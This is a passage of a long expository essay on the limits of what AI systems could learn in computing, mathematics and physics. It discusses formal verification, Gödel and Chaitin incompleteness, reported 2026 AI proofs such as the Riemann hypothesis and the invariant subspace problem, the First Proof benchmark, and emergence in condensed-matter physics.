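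In practice the gain is tiny. For a million numbers, $n^{1.9992}$ is about 1% smaller than $n^2$, and a list would need more than $10^{376}$ numbers before it was half as large, even ignoring the new method's extra overhead. The result matters more as evidence about whether the basic theory of algorithms was complete. Any computer science student could understand the question, and specialists already had everything they needed to answer it. The algorithm modifies one that Don Coppersmith published in 1982 and uses an identity that Arnold Schönhage published in 1981. Alman and Vassilevska Williams had tried similar approaches with other identities and failed.

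The new algorithm doesn't speed up every such problem, including satisfiability, which asks whether some assignment of true and false to a logical formula's $n$ variables makes the formula true. No known method for solving satisfiability in general is substantially faster than trying all $2^n$ assignments, and the new algorithm doesn't show whether one exists.

### Proving that real software works

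Rice's theorem rules out a program that can check all software, but an engineer needs proofs only about particular programs and can rewrite one that is too hard to verify. Claude has now written such proofs and rewritten such programs on a large scale. It proved security properties of the compiled code of 123 open-source libraries (Anthropic, *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale*, 2026) and found bugs that had gone undetected for years.

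The project, a collaboration with the verification company Theorem, began with fuzz tests, which run a program on many generated inputs to find crashes. Claude turned these tests into mathematical statements and proved that 239 entry points in the libraries would not crash under stated conditions. RBC-Ukraine's *Скрытые ошибки в ПО* reports that the proofs came to about 180 million lines, which Rocq (formerly Coq) checked automatically. When Claude found a bug, it could repair the code and prove the repaired version. One bug, in an image decoder, appeared only with about 64 MB of input and more than 2 GB of memory. The guarantees cover only the properties and inputs in each proof, and only single-threaded programs running on a model of Linux.

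Kleppmann (2025), in *Prediction*, had argued that AI is well suited to this work because a mistaken proof does no harm, since the checker rejects it and the AI tries again. That kind of feedback also helped a team of Claude agents complete one of the longest programming tasks on record. Over 11 days, they wrote a computer-checked proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 13 million lines of Lean, with only occasional high-level guidance from people, according to TechRadar's *Anthropic 'formalizes' Fermat's Last Theorem like never before using Claude*. Mereja's *AI machine-checks Fermat's Last Theorem after 11 days in Lean* reports that an early run stalled because the agents lost track of the project's state. They succeeded after getting a shared map of which theorems depended on which.

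These achievements are impressive, but they don't show that agents can handle every software project of the same length. The statement of Fermat's Last Theorem is one line long and never changes, and an agent can use Lean at any moment to check whether a step is valid. Most software has no short, fixed statement of what it must do. Metz notes in *Cyber Defence* that someone must specify how an application should behave before an AI system can prove that it behaves that way.

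Tolmach and Klaus (2026), in *The proof is in the spec*, argue that as proofs become easier to produce, the specification becomes the bottleneck. They work for a company that sells verification, so they have a stake in this view, but their examples support it. To prove that a queue in a program works, someone has to decide what "works" means, such as that items leave in the order they arrived or that no two users can block each other. A proof about a model of a program is also useless if the model is wrong. In one benchmark, researchers asked Claude for a formal model of how Etcd, a widely used database, keeps its copies in agreement. Etcd uses a published method called Raft, and Claude returned essentially the model from the original Raft paper, which passed every check but had little to do with Etcd. Across leading AI models, such specifications scored almost 100% for correct syntax and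 about 46% for agreement with the code.

### Knowing what a program is for

In *Programming as Theory Building* (1985), the Danish computer scientist Peter Naur argued that the main product of programming is the programmers' understanding of the program, which he called their theory, rather than the program's text. A programmer with this theory can explain how each part of the program relates to something in the world, why it is written as it is, and how best to meet a new demand. Naur thought that no documentation could fully convey the theory. His main example was a compiler that a second team wanted to extend. The second team had the full code, extensive documentation and advice from the original team, yet several of its proposals ignored facilities already built into the design. The original team spotted this at once and suggested simpler solutions.

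A recent experiment by Anthropic gives a rough measure of how much knowing a program's purpose helps an AI system. Help Net Security's *Anthropic's AI bug tests uncover previously undisclosed flaws* (2026) describes how researchers tested Claude Mythos 5 on 21 known logic bugs, in which software breaks a rule it is supposed to follow. When the model had to work out the rule from the source code, its best method found 11 of the bugs. When the researchers supplied the rule, one method found all 21 and another found 20. The comparison probably exaggerates the value of knowing a program's purpose, because the researchers supplied the exact rule that the bug broke, so the model also learned where to look.

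The experiment also provides evidence against Naur. Working from the code alone, Claude Sonnet 4.5 found one of the bugs, Opus 4.5 found five and Mythos 5.2 found 15. Later models remembered many of the older bugs from training, but of the nine that no model recognised, the three models found zero, one and five respectively. So newer models can reconstruct more of a program's intended rules from its text. An agent can also read more of the old discussions and change history than a newly hired programmer would have time for. Naur's claim that the theory cannot be written down looks too strong for rules that leave evidence in the code or these records.

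A programmer may add an odd delay to a program because one customer's equipment needs it, and never record the reason. An AI system could ask the programmer or test the equipment, but it could not derive the reason from the definition of the language. Users may not know what they need until they have tried a program, and Metz reports that designers cannot anticipate everything that will go wrong once people start using it. An AI system that had mastered every algorithm would still have to learn from users what they need and what goes wrong.

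## Mathematics: a page of axioms and no last theorem

Unlike software, pure mathematics has no users whose needs a system must learn about. Once mathematicians have chosen their axioms, every theorem follows from them. In some parts of mathematics, full mastery is possible in principle, because a single program can answer every question.

### Fields that a program can master

In 1929 Mojżesz Presburger, a student in Warsaw, found a procedure that decides whether any given statement about adding whole numbers is true. The statements can use "and", "or", "not", "for every" and "there is", but not multiplication of one variable by another. One such statement is that 3-cent and 5-cent stamps can make up every amount from 8 cents up.

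Richard Büchi published a later version of the procedure in 1960 that is easier to picture. To check whether $x + y = z$, a simple machine reads the three numbers in binary, one column at a time from the right, and only has to remember whether it is carrying a 1. Running two machines side by side handles "and", and swapping a machine's yes and no answers handles "not". For "there is a $y$", the machine no longer reads the digits of $y$, so it keeps track of every state it could be in for some choice of those digits. "For every" means that there is no counterexample, so it can be built from "not" and "there is". A diagram of the finished machine then shows whether the whole statement is true.

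Keeping track of all those possible states can take a lot of computation, since a machine with $n$ states can turn into one with $2^n$. Michael Fischer and Michael Rabin proved in 1974 that, for some statements with $n$ symbols, every decision procedure needs at least $2^{2^{cn}}$ steps, where $c$ is a fixed positive number. If $c$ were 1/10, a statement of 100 symbols could take $2^{1024}$ steps, or about $10^{308}$. Most statements that come up in practice are far easier, and tools for checking software routinely use descendants of Presburger's procedure.

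In 1948 Alfred Tarski published a procedure for the real numbers that allows multiplication as well. It removes each "there is" in turn. For example, the statement that there is a real number $x$ with $x^2 + bx + c = 0$ is equivalent to $b^2 - 4c \geq 0$, which no longer mentions $x$. Once all the variables are gone, only comparisons between particular numbers remain. Coordinates turn points into numbers, so the procedure also covers elementary geometry.

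A well-known geometry problem illustrates the gap between having such a procedure and having the answer. Isaac Newton and David Gregory are said to have disagreed in 1694 about whether thirteen equal balls can all touch a fourteenth of the same size. The question can be written as a statement about 39 real numbers, three coordinates for each of the thirteen balls, and Tarski's procedure would settle it if a computer could ever finish running it. Kurt Schütte and Bartel van der Waerden proved by an ordinary argument in 1953 that they cannot all touch it.

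| Numbers | Operations allowed | Can one program decide every statement? |
|---|---|---|
| Whole | addition | yes (Presburger, 1929) |
| Whole | multiplication | yes (Skolem, 1930) |
| Real | both | yes (Tarski, 1948) |
| Whole | both | no (Church, 1936) |

Whole numbers with both addition and multiplication are harder because statements about them can describe computer programs. Tarski's language for the real numbers can't describe programs in general, because it has no way to single out the whole numbers among the reals.

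### Gödel's theorem from the halting problem

Kurt Gödel published his first incompleteness theorem in 1931, and J. Barkley Rosser strengthened it in 1936. Rosser's version applies to any list of axioms that meets three conditions:

- some program can print the axioms one after another;
- the axioms are consistent, so nobody can derive a contradiction from them;
- they are strong enough to prove basic facts about adding and multiplying whole numbers.

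Any such list of axioms leaves some statement about whole numbers independent, meaning that the axioms neither prove nor refute it. Gödel's original theorem assumed slightly more than consistency.

The theorem follows from the halting problem if one also assumes that the axioms prove nothing false about which programs halt. A whole number can encode a program's text or the full record of its run, so "program P halts" becomes a statement of arithmetic. If the axioms settled every statement of this kind, a program could decide whether P halts by searching all possible proofs, shortest first, until it found one that P halts or one that it doesn't. But no program can decide halting in every case, so for some P the axioms prove neither. That P never halts, because if it did, the record of its run would yield a proof that it halts. So "P never halts" is a true statement that the axioms can't prove.

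bbchallenge's *Advanced topics on Busy Beavers* gives a more direct example, a machine that searches for a proof that it will never stop, and stops if it finds one. If it did stop, the axioms would have proved something false. So if the axioms are sound, the machine runs forever and they can't prove that it does. A person or an AI system can see this only by trusting that the axioms are sound, which is itself something the axioms can't prove.

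Researchers have written out such machines in full for ZFC, the standard axioms of set theory. In 2016 Yedidia and Aaronson described one with 7,910 states in *A Relatively Small Turing Machine Whose Behavior Is Independent of Set Theory*. The smallest known has 215 states, according to BusyBeaverWiki's *Logical independence*. Vladimir Reshetnikov found it on 21 October 2026, and its table has only 430 entries. The machine goes through all possible proofs in set theory and halts if one proves that 0 = 1. If set theory is consistent, the machine never halts. But ZFC can't prove this, because no consistent list of axioms of this kind can prove its own consistency (Gödel's second incompleteness theorem).

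The record had stood at 432 states for more than a year before it fell four times in ten days that October. AI models helped with three of the improvements by suggesting designs or writing the computer-checked proofs. It is unclear how much smaller such a machine could be. Five states are too few, because researchers have settled every five-state machine by methods available in ZFC. Aaronson has tentatively suggested that independence from ZFC begins at seven, eight or nine states.

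### Why more axioms don't finish the job

An obvious response is to add the consistency of ZFC as an axiom. The longer list of axioms proves that the 215-state machine never halts. But it also meets Gödel's conditions, so it can't prove its own consistency, or that a new machine searching it for contradictions never halts. Mathematicians have studied much stronger additions, called large cardinal axioms, which assert that certain very large infinite sets exist. BusyBeaverWiki lists a 493-state machine for which one of these stronger systems can't determine whether it halts.

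Adding infinitely many axioms doesn't help either, as long as some program can list them. Taking every true statement about whole numbers as an axiom would settle every question in arithmetic, but no program could list those axioms, so nobody could check whether a given statement was one of them. An AI system that kept inventing new axioms without taking in outside information would run into the same limit, because it would itself be a program that lists its axioms.

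Gregory Chaitin proved a version of the incompleteness theorem that concerns information. The complexity $K(x)$ of a string of digits $x$ is the length of the shortest program that prints it. A string of a million zeros has low complexity because a short program can print it. A record of a million coin tosses almost certainly has complexity close to a million bits, because there are far fewer short programs than possible records. Fewer than one in a million such records can be printed by a program at least 20 bits shorter than the record.

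Chaitin showed that for any list of axioms that meets Gödel's conditions and proves nothing false, there is a number $L$ such that the axioms can't prove $K(x) > L$ for any particular string $x$. His proof uses a program that searches for a proof of some statement of this form and prints the $x$ it mentions. Writing $L$ into the program takes only about $\log_2 L$ bits, so when $L$ is large enough, the whole program is shorter than $L$ bits. If the search succeeded, the program would print a string that no program that short can print, so the search never succeeds. For ZFC, $L$ is far below a million in any convenient programming language, because a program that searches through ZFC's proofs can be as small as the 215-state machine. ZFC therefore can't prove that any particular record of a million coin tosses is nearly incompressible, even though almost all of them are.

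Chaitin concluded that a theory can't yield theorems containing more information than its axioms. The philosopher Panu Raatikainen objected that $L$ is a poor measure of what axioms contain, since it depends on the programming language and a much stronger theory need not have a larger $L$. His objection undermines Chaitin's interpretation, but not the theorem. For any finite list of axioms, there are still infinitely many truths of the form $K(x) > L$, and the axioms can't prove any of them.

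### Do the missing truths matter?

Machines that search for contradictions in set theory are contrived examples, and few people care about the complexity of a particular string. A mathematician could accept Gödel's theorem and still expect every interesting question to have an answer in ZFC.

The continuum hypothesis is the best-known counterexample. Georg Cantor conjectured in 1878 that no infinite set is larger than the set of whole numbers and smaller than the set of real numbers. David Hilbert put the question first on his list of problems in 1900. Gödel proved in 1938 that ZFC can't refute the hypothesis, and Paul Cohen proved in 1963 that ZFC can't prove it. The usual large cardinal axioms don't settle it either. In 1974 Saharon Shelah showed that ZFC also can't settle the Whitehead problem, a question from algebra.

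Questions about whole numbers provide weaker support. A Goodstein sequence starts with a number written in powers of 2, with the exponents also written that way. The next term comes from replacing every 2 with a 3 and subtracting 1, the one after that from replacing every 3 with a 4 and subtracting 1, and so on. Starting from 4, which is $2^2$, the next terms are 26, 41, 60 and 83. Reuben Goodstein proved in 1944 that the sequence eventually reaches zero from any starting number, although from 4 it takes more than $10^{100{,}000{,}000}$ steps. Laurence Kirby and Jeff Paris showed in 1982 that the standard axioms for whole numbers, the Peano axioms, can't prove Goodstein's theorem. But the axioms of set theory can, so the example doesn't show that ZFC is too weak. BusyBeaverWiki also cites a polynomial equation, constructed by Merlin Carl and Boris Moroz in 2012, for which ZFC can't settle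 whether there are whole-number solutions. The equation looks like ordinary number theory, but Carl and Moroz built it to encode proofs in set theory.

The objection is largely right about number theory, where no famous conjecture has turned out to be independent of ZFC. Many conjectures that looked hopeless for generations, including Fermat's Last Theorem, were eventually proved by ordinary means. But a mathematician who ignored every unprovable statement would still never run out of work. No general method can calculate, from the length of a provable statement, a limit on the length of its shortest proof. If one could, a program could check every proof up to that limit and so decide which programs halt. Some short, provable statements therefore have proofs far too long for anyone to find by searching, and proving any of them takes new ideas, such as better definitions or stronger axioms.

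### What AI systems proved in 2026

This year's results are the best evidence so far of how much an AI system can derive from axioms that mathematicians already had. In July Alpöge used Claude Fable 5 to find a counterexample to the 1939 Jacobian conjecture in three or more dimensions. According to the conjecture, if a rule that moves the points of a space by polynomial formulas never flattens or folds the space near any point, in a precise sense, then another polynomial rule reverses it. SciTechDaily's *AI Helps Crack an 87-Year-Old Math Conjecture With One Tiny Formula* reports that the counterexample fits in a single social media post. Generations of specialists had missed it, although it is simple enough for an undergraduate to check.

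On 6 October, a month after announcing a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, OpenAI released 722 manuscripts in 372 groups of related results. The Indian Express' *OpenAI releases 372 groups of math results from unreleased frontier AI model* reports that the company had given an internal model about 4,000 problems, and that the average result used about as much computing as three hours of ChatGPT Pro thinking. One agent working from one prompt produced nearly all of them. Even if every manuscript answered a different problem, more than four-fifths of the problems would have no manuscript in the release.

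Many mathematicians were most struck by the proof, by OpenAI's model, of a weaker form of the Riemann hypothesis. The full hypothesis places certain zeros of the zeta function on a single line. Earlier mathematicians had excluded zeros only from a region that keeps narrowing, but the model excluded them from a strip of constant width. In *‘Breathtaking’, ‘devastating’*, Alex Kontorovich of Rutgers University told Roberts that for a human this would be "an instant Fields Medal".

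The quality of the rest is harder to judge. Qubit's *„A matematika történetének legjelentősebb pillanata”* (2026) reports that OpenAI supplied Lean proofs for the main results of 162 manuscripts and warned that some of the others might contain errors. According to *New Math from OpenAI* (2026), by the blogger thezvi, OpenAI soon withdrew three manuscripts, none of which had a Lean proof. Peter Woit of Columbia University dismissed the release as a "slopocalypse". Alvaro Lozano-Robledo of the University of Connecticut asked why the company wanted to publish hundreds of unchecked solutions at once.

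Alpöge's proof of the full Riemann hypothesis in November had the opposite problem, since it was certainly correct but hard to understand. He released a four-page note and 17 million lines of Lean. Mint reports that the Lean community ran the proof through several checkers, two of which have been formally proven never to accept an incorrect argument. In his note, which thezvi quotes at length in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, Alpöge says the argument descends from Sergei Stepanov's proof of a related result, in which polynomials take the place of whole numbers. He pointed Claude towards a promising combination of ideas, and near the end Claude "far outpaced" him. The method also proves a more general form of the hypothesis.

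On 2 December Anthropic published Claude's solution to the invariant subspace problem. Hilbert space extends ordinary geometry to infinitely many dimensions, and an operator transforms the points of a space in a regular way, for instance by stretching or rotating it. Mathematicians had asked for decades whether every operator on Hilbert space maps some smaller, nonzero subspace into itself. Claude proved that the answer is no by building a counterexample as the limit of operators on larger and larger finite-dimensional spaces, with tiny changes linking copies of the earlier ones.

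That paper is five pages long, with 3,640 lines of Lean. CafeF's *AI tuyên bố giải được bài toán bế tắc hàng chục năm* (2026) traces the idea to a September OpenAI draft on a weaker problem, which Claude read nine days before it produced the proof. A proof checker doesn't test whether the formal statement expresses the intended question. Go Check Yourself's *GCY's audit of the claimed counterexample to the invariant subspace problem* (2026) examined this separately and confirmed that the two match. The proof also passed three independent checkers.

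AI agents also made known mathematics more secure. In October, a month after Claude's computer-checked proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, the company Axiom Math announced one for the classification of finite simple groups, the basic building blocks of finite symmetries. Dozens of agents took 24 days to formalise the human proof, which runs to about 15,000 pages. They found errors in the published arguments, most of them minor, so there was still something to learn about a theorem that mathematicians had relied on for decades.

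### First Proof: problems without selected successes

Tao (2026) points out in *Mathematics in the age of AI* that announcements of breakthroughs are a biased sample, because companies publicise successes more than failures. First Proof, a project run by four mathematicians, avoids this bias by choosing ten problems in advance. Each problem arose in a mathematician's own research and has a human proof that nobody has made public.

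| Round in 2026 | Longest human proof allowed | Solved by at least one system | Grading |
|---|---|---|---|
| February | 5 pages | at least 6 of 10 | informal online discussion |
| June | 8 pages | 7 of 10 | two or three referees per solution |
| October | 12 pages | 10 of 10 | two or three referees per solution |

The February figure comes from the Harvard Mathematics Department, which also notes that some solutions were nearly impossible to vet and that it was hard to tell how much people had helped. The organisers ran the later tests themselves. In October the best system, ProofCouncil, solved nine problems for $1,888, and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved seven for $36, according to First Proof (2026). In June ProofCouncil had solved seven, and an earlier OpenAI model, ChatGPT 5.5 Pro, had solved five. *Continual Graph Memory and Community Infrastructure for AI-Assisted Mathematical Discovery*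 (2026) reports that the other three systems in the October round solved four, three and none. Anthropic's system, which solved three, left five problems blank in a round that penalised wrong answers.

*From Solvers to Research* (2026) warns against combining the June and October scores into one success rate, since both the problems and the scoring changed. The improvement is still hard to dismiss, because the limit on the length of the human proofs rose each time.

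*First Proof Second Batch* (Abouzaid, Srivastava and colleagues, 2026) also reports that the systems did best on problems that resembled published results. Three of the four systems solved a problem in discrete geometry by adapting an earlier proof by the problem's contributor, sometimes line by line and without citing it. No system made substantial progress on one problem in metric geometry. But one system solved a problem about random processes with a new approach that impressed the June referees, so the systems were not only recombining familiar proofs.

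People had already found fairly short proofs for all of these problems. A high score shows that AI can do much of what working mathematicians do when they prove things, but not that it could answer every question in those fields.

### Is the stock of open problems shrinking?

The lists of famous unsolved problems are getting shorter. Qubit cites an independent estimate that the October release might solve as many as 90 of the 500 most important open problems, though OpenAI has not endorsed the estimate. Five of the seven Millennium Prize Problems, each worth a million dollars, were still unsolved at that point, including the Riemann hypothesis.

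Solving a problem tends to raise new ones, however. The Komlós conjecture concerns arrows, each at most one unit long, in a space of any dimension. It states that one can always add some arrows and subtract the rest so that every coordinate of the total stays within a fixed limit, which is the same for any number of arrows or dimensions. *Proving the Komlós conjecture slowly* (2026) describes how, after the first proof, other researchers answered questions beyond the original conjecture. They lowered the limit from about 7.5 to about 6.9, found proofs that use far less mathematical machinery, and developed one that comes with an algorithm for choosing which arrows to add and which to subtract.

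Other solutions left part of the original problem open. The Jacobian counterexample does not settle the two-dimensional case, which Ludwig Kraus posed in 1884. The October release included a faster method for multiplying large tables of numbers, with a running time of about $n^{2.25}$ for tables with $n$ rows and columns, but it left open how close the running time can get to $n^2$. A solution can also settle many questions at once. Many published theorems assumed the Riemann hypothesis, and they now hold without that condition.

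There appears to be no count comparing new questions with solved ones, and any count would depend on which questions are worth including. The good problems that people have already posed could run out, even though Gödel's theorem implies that the supply of true statements can't. Litt (2026), in *The End of Mathematics*, reports that three groups proved a conjecture of Uriel Feige almost simultaneously, and that AI companies have been replicating one another's results. One would expect this if many powerful systems were working through the same limited list of problems.

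Much then depends on whether AI can pose good questions as well as answer them. Abouzaid and colleagues consider finding interesting conjectures and the right definitions at least as important as proving theorems, but have no concrete proposal for testing AI systems on these skills. If AI systems are poor at them, mathematicians could run short of good problems while most mathematical truths remain unknown.

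### What mathematicians want from a proof

After OpenAI announced its Navier–Stokes solution, Aaronson wrote that he didn't expect anyone to need him to prove a theorem ever again. Quanta Magazine's *Is AI the End of Math As We Know It?* (2026) quotes him and describes a talk that Ken Ono of Axiom Math gave in Berkeley two days after the announcement. Ono told about 150 students and academics that they might be entering a profession that would no longer exist, and the angry audience interrupted him on every slide. Others welcomed the change. Alpöge thought the October release was obviously the most significant moment in the history of mathematics, even though it came from a competitor of his employer.

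This disagreement is partly about jobs and credit and partly about what counts as mathematical knowledge. Litt describes a future in which AI is far better than people at mathematics, yet progress stalls. Universities keep rewarding papers, so researchers have AI systems choose conjectures and prove them, and nobody reads the results. Mathematicians stop discussing unfinished work because a model could complete it from a few key ideas. Eventually AI systems build the theories as well, and it is unclear who is engaging with them. Litt says this is not a prediction and that he expects mathematicians to adapt. But the scenario makes sense only if progress means more than accumulating correct theorems.

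Tao reaches a similar view by asking what mathematicians want when they solve a problem. They want a proof that someone has verified, that other mathematicians can follow and use in their own work, and that eventually becomes part of the standard theory. Progress on one of these goals used to bring progress on the rest, so nobody had to separate them. AI now speeds up the early stages far more than the later ones. Tao would regard a proof that no human can properly explain as incomplete, even if a computer has checked it. He also worries about prose that is too polished, because a human author's awkward passages often show readers where the difficulty lies.

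The Riemann proof fits his description. The Fields medallist James Maynard was thrilled that the problem had been solved but found it "slightly unsatisfying", and noted that no human yet fully understands the proof, according to International Business Times' *Claude-Assisted Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). The computer scientist Russell Impagliazzo, who had helped to propose a hypothesis that AI models disproved, told AFP that people who solve a problem also share the thinking that led them there, and that this thinking is often worth more than the solution (The Standard, *Shock, vindication, regret*, 2026).

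People enjoy understanding mathematics and build careers on it, but understanding also produces further results, so it affects how much an AI system would have left to learn. Tao notes that AI systems owe their success to training on theories that mathematicians spent centuries refining. The invariant subspace proof grew out of a draft on a weaker problem, and the simpler proofs of the Komlós conjecture helped researchers see which parts of the original argument were necessary.

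So a system that has a correct proof may still have much to learn about why the theorem is true and what else the argument can be used for. In Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem*, Tao explains that mathematicians prize problems like the Riemann hypothesis partly because they expect a solution to require a new kind of mathematics or a new connection between fields. Jonathan Keating of Oxford told Hindustan Times, in *AI has conquered mathematics’ greatest challenge*, that OpenAI's weaker result mostly combined things people had already toyed with, whereas Alpöge's proof looked completely different at first glance. In Business Standard's *Riemann puzzle*, Alpöge concedes that his Lean code is "full of garbage" and says he expects the argument can be made much simpler. Nobody has worked out which of the code's 17 million lines contain the new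 mathematics.

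## Physics: known laws and unknown behaviour

Unlike mathematicians, who choose their axioms, physicists have to discover which laws hold in the world. Once they know the laws, it may seem that only calculation remains. The French mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace expressed this idea in 1814. He imagined an intellect that knew every force in nature and the situation of every object at one instant, and that could analyse all this information. It would be uncertain about nothing, and the future would be as plain to it as the past. The philosopher David Chalmers has since proposed a version that covers truths of every kind.

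Laplace's intellect would need the correct laws, a complete record of the present, and the capacity to work out what follows. Physicists have most of the laws but are much further from having the other two.

### Predictions that physics would end

In lectures at Cornell University in 1964, Richard Feynman compared discovering the fundamental laws to discovering America, which can be done only once. He thought the age of discovery would end either when physicists had found all the laws or when experiments became so difficult and expensive that the last few phenomena took longer and longer to explain.

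Albert Michelson said in 1894 that physicists had probably established most of the grand underlying principles of physics, and he repeated a colleague's remark that future truths would lie in the sixth decimal place of measurements. Within eleven years, physicists had discovered X-rays, radioactivity and the electron, and had published the first papers on quantum theory and relativity.

Stephen Hawking devoted his inaugural lecture at Cambridge in 1980 to the possibility that physicists would have a complete theory by the end of the century. In 2002 he said he had changed his mind, partly because of Gödel's theorem, and was glad the search would never end. Gödel's theorem is a weak reason for changing his mind, because the laws of physics could be complete, as the rules of chess are, even if nobody can work out all their consequences.

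The more limited claim that physicists have all the laws they need for everyday matter is much better supported than Michelson's. His contemporaries could not explain why the Sun shines or why hot iron glows red, whereas today's gaps are further from ordinary life. The physicist Sean Carroll argues from quantum field theory that if an unknown particle noticeably affected ordinary atoms, collisions between ordinary particles would also produce it, and physicists would have seen it in their accelerators. If he is right, engineers and doctors have little to gain from any fundamental law that is still missing.

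### What the laws still lack

Physicists describe gravity with general relativity, and the other forces and all known particles with a theory called the Standard Model. They have no confirmed theory that combines the two, which they would need to describe the first instants of the universe. Neither theory explains dark matter, an unseen substance that outweighs ordinary matter by about five to one. Physicists also have to measure at least 19 numbers in the Standard Model, such as those that set the masses of the particles, because no known principle fixes them.

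Reasoning alone can't fill most of these gaps, because several consistent theories fit everything observed so far. In the original Standard Model, for example, particles called neutrinos have no mass, but a model in which they have mass is just as consistent. In 1998 physicists at a detector in Japan showed that neutrinos change from one type to another as they travel, which requires mass. A perfect reasoner who knew only the earlier data could have listed both possibilities but could not have known which was true.

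Similarly, the astrophysicist Adam Frank argues in *What Does AI Solving Hard Math Problems Really Mean?* (2026) that we can learn little about the rest of science from this year's mathematical results, because an AI system can help to design a new experiment but can't predict its result. This is too strong as a general rule. Theorists predicted the Higgs boson in 1964, 48 years before anyone detected it. But they could not say how heavy it would be, and the experiment might have found nothing.

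Some of the necessary observations may never be possible. Physicists expect the effects of quantum gravity to become strong in collisions about a million billion times as energetic as those in the Large Hadron Collider, the most powerful accelerator. An AI system could still work out the correct theory without those observations if just one theory fit everything already known, but nobody has shown that this is true.

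The mathematics of the known laws is also unfinished. The Standard Model relies on Yang–Mills theory, whose predictions match experiments, but mathematicians have long been unsure whether the theory can be defined rigorously. On 26 October OpenAI announced that its model had proved such a definition exists. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up* (2026) reports that a committee of five physicists is deciding what to do with the unreleased 1,147-page proof, and that many physicists consider the question largely irrelevant to their work.

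### More is different

The physicist Philip Anderson's *More Is Different* (1972) is the classic argument that knowing the fundamental laws does not make it possible to reconstruct the universe from them. Anderson accepted that everything in nature obeys the same fundamental laws, but he argued that new regularities appear at each larger scale and that finding them takes as much creativity as finding the laws for the parts.

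Iron, for example, can be magnetic at room temperature but abruptly loses its magnetism above 770 °C. In the simplest model of a magnet, each atom is an arrow that points up or down. Two neighbouring arrows have energy $-J$ if they point the same way and $+J$ if they point opposite ways, and heat flips arrows at random. The energy rule stays the same if up and down are swapped, and it contains no special temperature.

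Suppose each arrow has $z$ neighbours and the average arrow has direction $m$, where $m = 1$ means that all point up and $m = 0$ means an even split. As a rough approximation, one can replace each neighbour by this average. An arrow then has energy $-zJm$ if it points up and $+zJm$ if it points down. The standard formula for how heat distributes energy gives its average direction at temperature $T$, which must again equal $m$:

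$$m = \tanh\left(\frac{zJm}{kT}\right)$$

Here $k$ is a constant that converts temperature into energy, and tanh is an S-shaped curve that has slope 1 at zero and flattens towards 1 and −1. If $kT$ is greater than $zJ$, the only solution is $m = 0$, so there is no magnetism. If $kT$ is smaller, two more solutions appear, one with most arrows up and one with most arrows down, and the block settles into one of them. So below a critical temperature the block has a preferred direction, although the rule for a pair favours neither. Anderson called this kind of change broken symmetry and made it his main example of how new regularities arise.

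The approximation gets the numbers wrong. For arrows on a flat square grid, it puts the critical value of $kT$ at $4J$, whereas Lars Onsager calculated in 1944 that it is about $2.27J$. It also predicts that the magnetism varies as $(T_c - T)^{0.5}$ just below the critical temperature $T_c$. In real magnets whose atoms line up along a single axis, the exponent is about 0.33. Physicists found almost the same exponent in boiling liquids, where it describes how the density difference between liquid and vapour vanishes at high pressure. Liquids and magnets have different parts and forces, so the exponent can't depend on most of those details. Someone who knew everything about the atoms of iron would still have had to notice that magnets and boiling liquids have this in common.

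In *The Theory of Everything* (2000), Robert Laughlin and David Pines pointed out that physicists have had the equation for the electrons and nuclei of everyday matter since the 1920s, and that nobody can solve it accurately for more than about ten particles. Yet some properties of large systems are extremely exact. When a thin layer of electrons is very cold and in a strong magnetic field, its sideways electrical resistance takes certain fixed values, accurate to better than one part in a billion, even though every sample has different impurities. Klaus von Klitzing discovered this by experiment in 1980. Laughlin and Pines concluded that such effects come from "higher organizing principles" that would still hold if the underlying equation were changed in many ways, and that physicists should look for these principles directly.

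Steven Weinberg defended reductionism in *Dreams of a Final Theory* (1992) as a claim about explanation, while agreeing that nobody would try to understand the weather by calculating the motion of quarks. He argued that if one keeps asking why a regularity holds, the answers lead to deeper and more general laws, never the other way. The shared exponent supports him, because in the early 1970s Kenneth Wilson explained why magnets and liquids must share it, starting from general features of their parts.

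The two sides therefore disagree less than their titles suggest. Weinberg's claim is about what follows from the laws, and Anderson's is about what people can work out from them. Anderson's question matters more to whether an AI system could master physics, and the historical record on it is mixed. Physicists discovered superconductivity, the flow of current without resistance, by accident in 1911. They had the relevant equation by 1926 but explained the effect only in 1957. They unexpectedly found a second family of superconductors in 1986 and were still arguing about its explanation decades later. But theorists predicted topological insulators, materials that conduct only at their edges or surfaces, and experimenters confirmed the first one in 2007, using a material theorists had proposed a year earlier. A better reasoner than any human would presumably make more predictions of this kind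 and rely less on accidental discoveries.

### A question about materials that no program can answer

Even a perfect reasoner could not answer every question about idealised materials. At low temperatures, a material's behaviour depends heavily on its spectral gap, the difference between its lowest possible energy and the next lowest. Only a material without a gap can absorb very small amounts of energy. In *Undecidability of the Spectral Gap* (2015), Toby Cubitt, David Perez-Garcia and Michael Wolf proved that no program can always determine from the rules for how particles interact whether a material has a gap.

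Their proof uses the halting problem. They designed an infinite flat grid of particles in which each particle interacts only with its neighbours, by the same rule everywhere. At the lowest energy, the particles form a pattern that contains squares of larger and larger sizes. Inside each square, the particles' state encodes as many steps of a Turing machine's run as fit. If the machine ever halts, it does so in every sufficiently large square, and this changes the energy. Cubitt and his colleagues arranged the interactions so that this change determines whether there is a gap. A program that could always detect gaps could therefore be used to determine whether any given machine halts.

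The result does not show that anyone will find a real material with an unknowable gap. Real samples are finite, so a large enough computer could in principle calculate their energies. The particles in the proof also have an enormous number of possible states, and their interactions need exact values that no known material has. Physicists have proved that many simpler models have a gap. The theorem does give a reason for caution about extrapolating, because a material like those in the proof could behave the same way at every size anyone could test and then differently at a larger one.

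### Equations for fluids

The equations for water and air are much more practical. Claude-Louis Navier and George Gabriel Stokes wrote them down in the first half of the nineteenth century:

$$\frac{\partial u}{\partial t} + (u \cdot \nabla)u = -\nabla p + \nu \Delta u + f, \qquad \nabla \cdot u = 0$$

The first equation is Newton's second law for a small parcel of fluid. The left side is the parcel's acceleration, where $u$ is velocity. The right side is the sum of the push from differences in pressure $p$, the friction between neighbouring parcels, which depends on the viscosity $\nu$, and any outside force $f$. The second equation means that the fluid can't be compressed. The difficulty comes mainly from $(u \cdot \nabla)u$, the velocity multiplied by its own variation from place to place. Through this term, large swirls create smaller and faster ones, while friction smooths them out.

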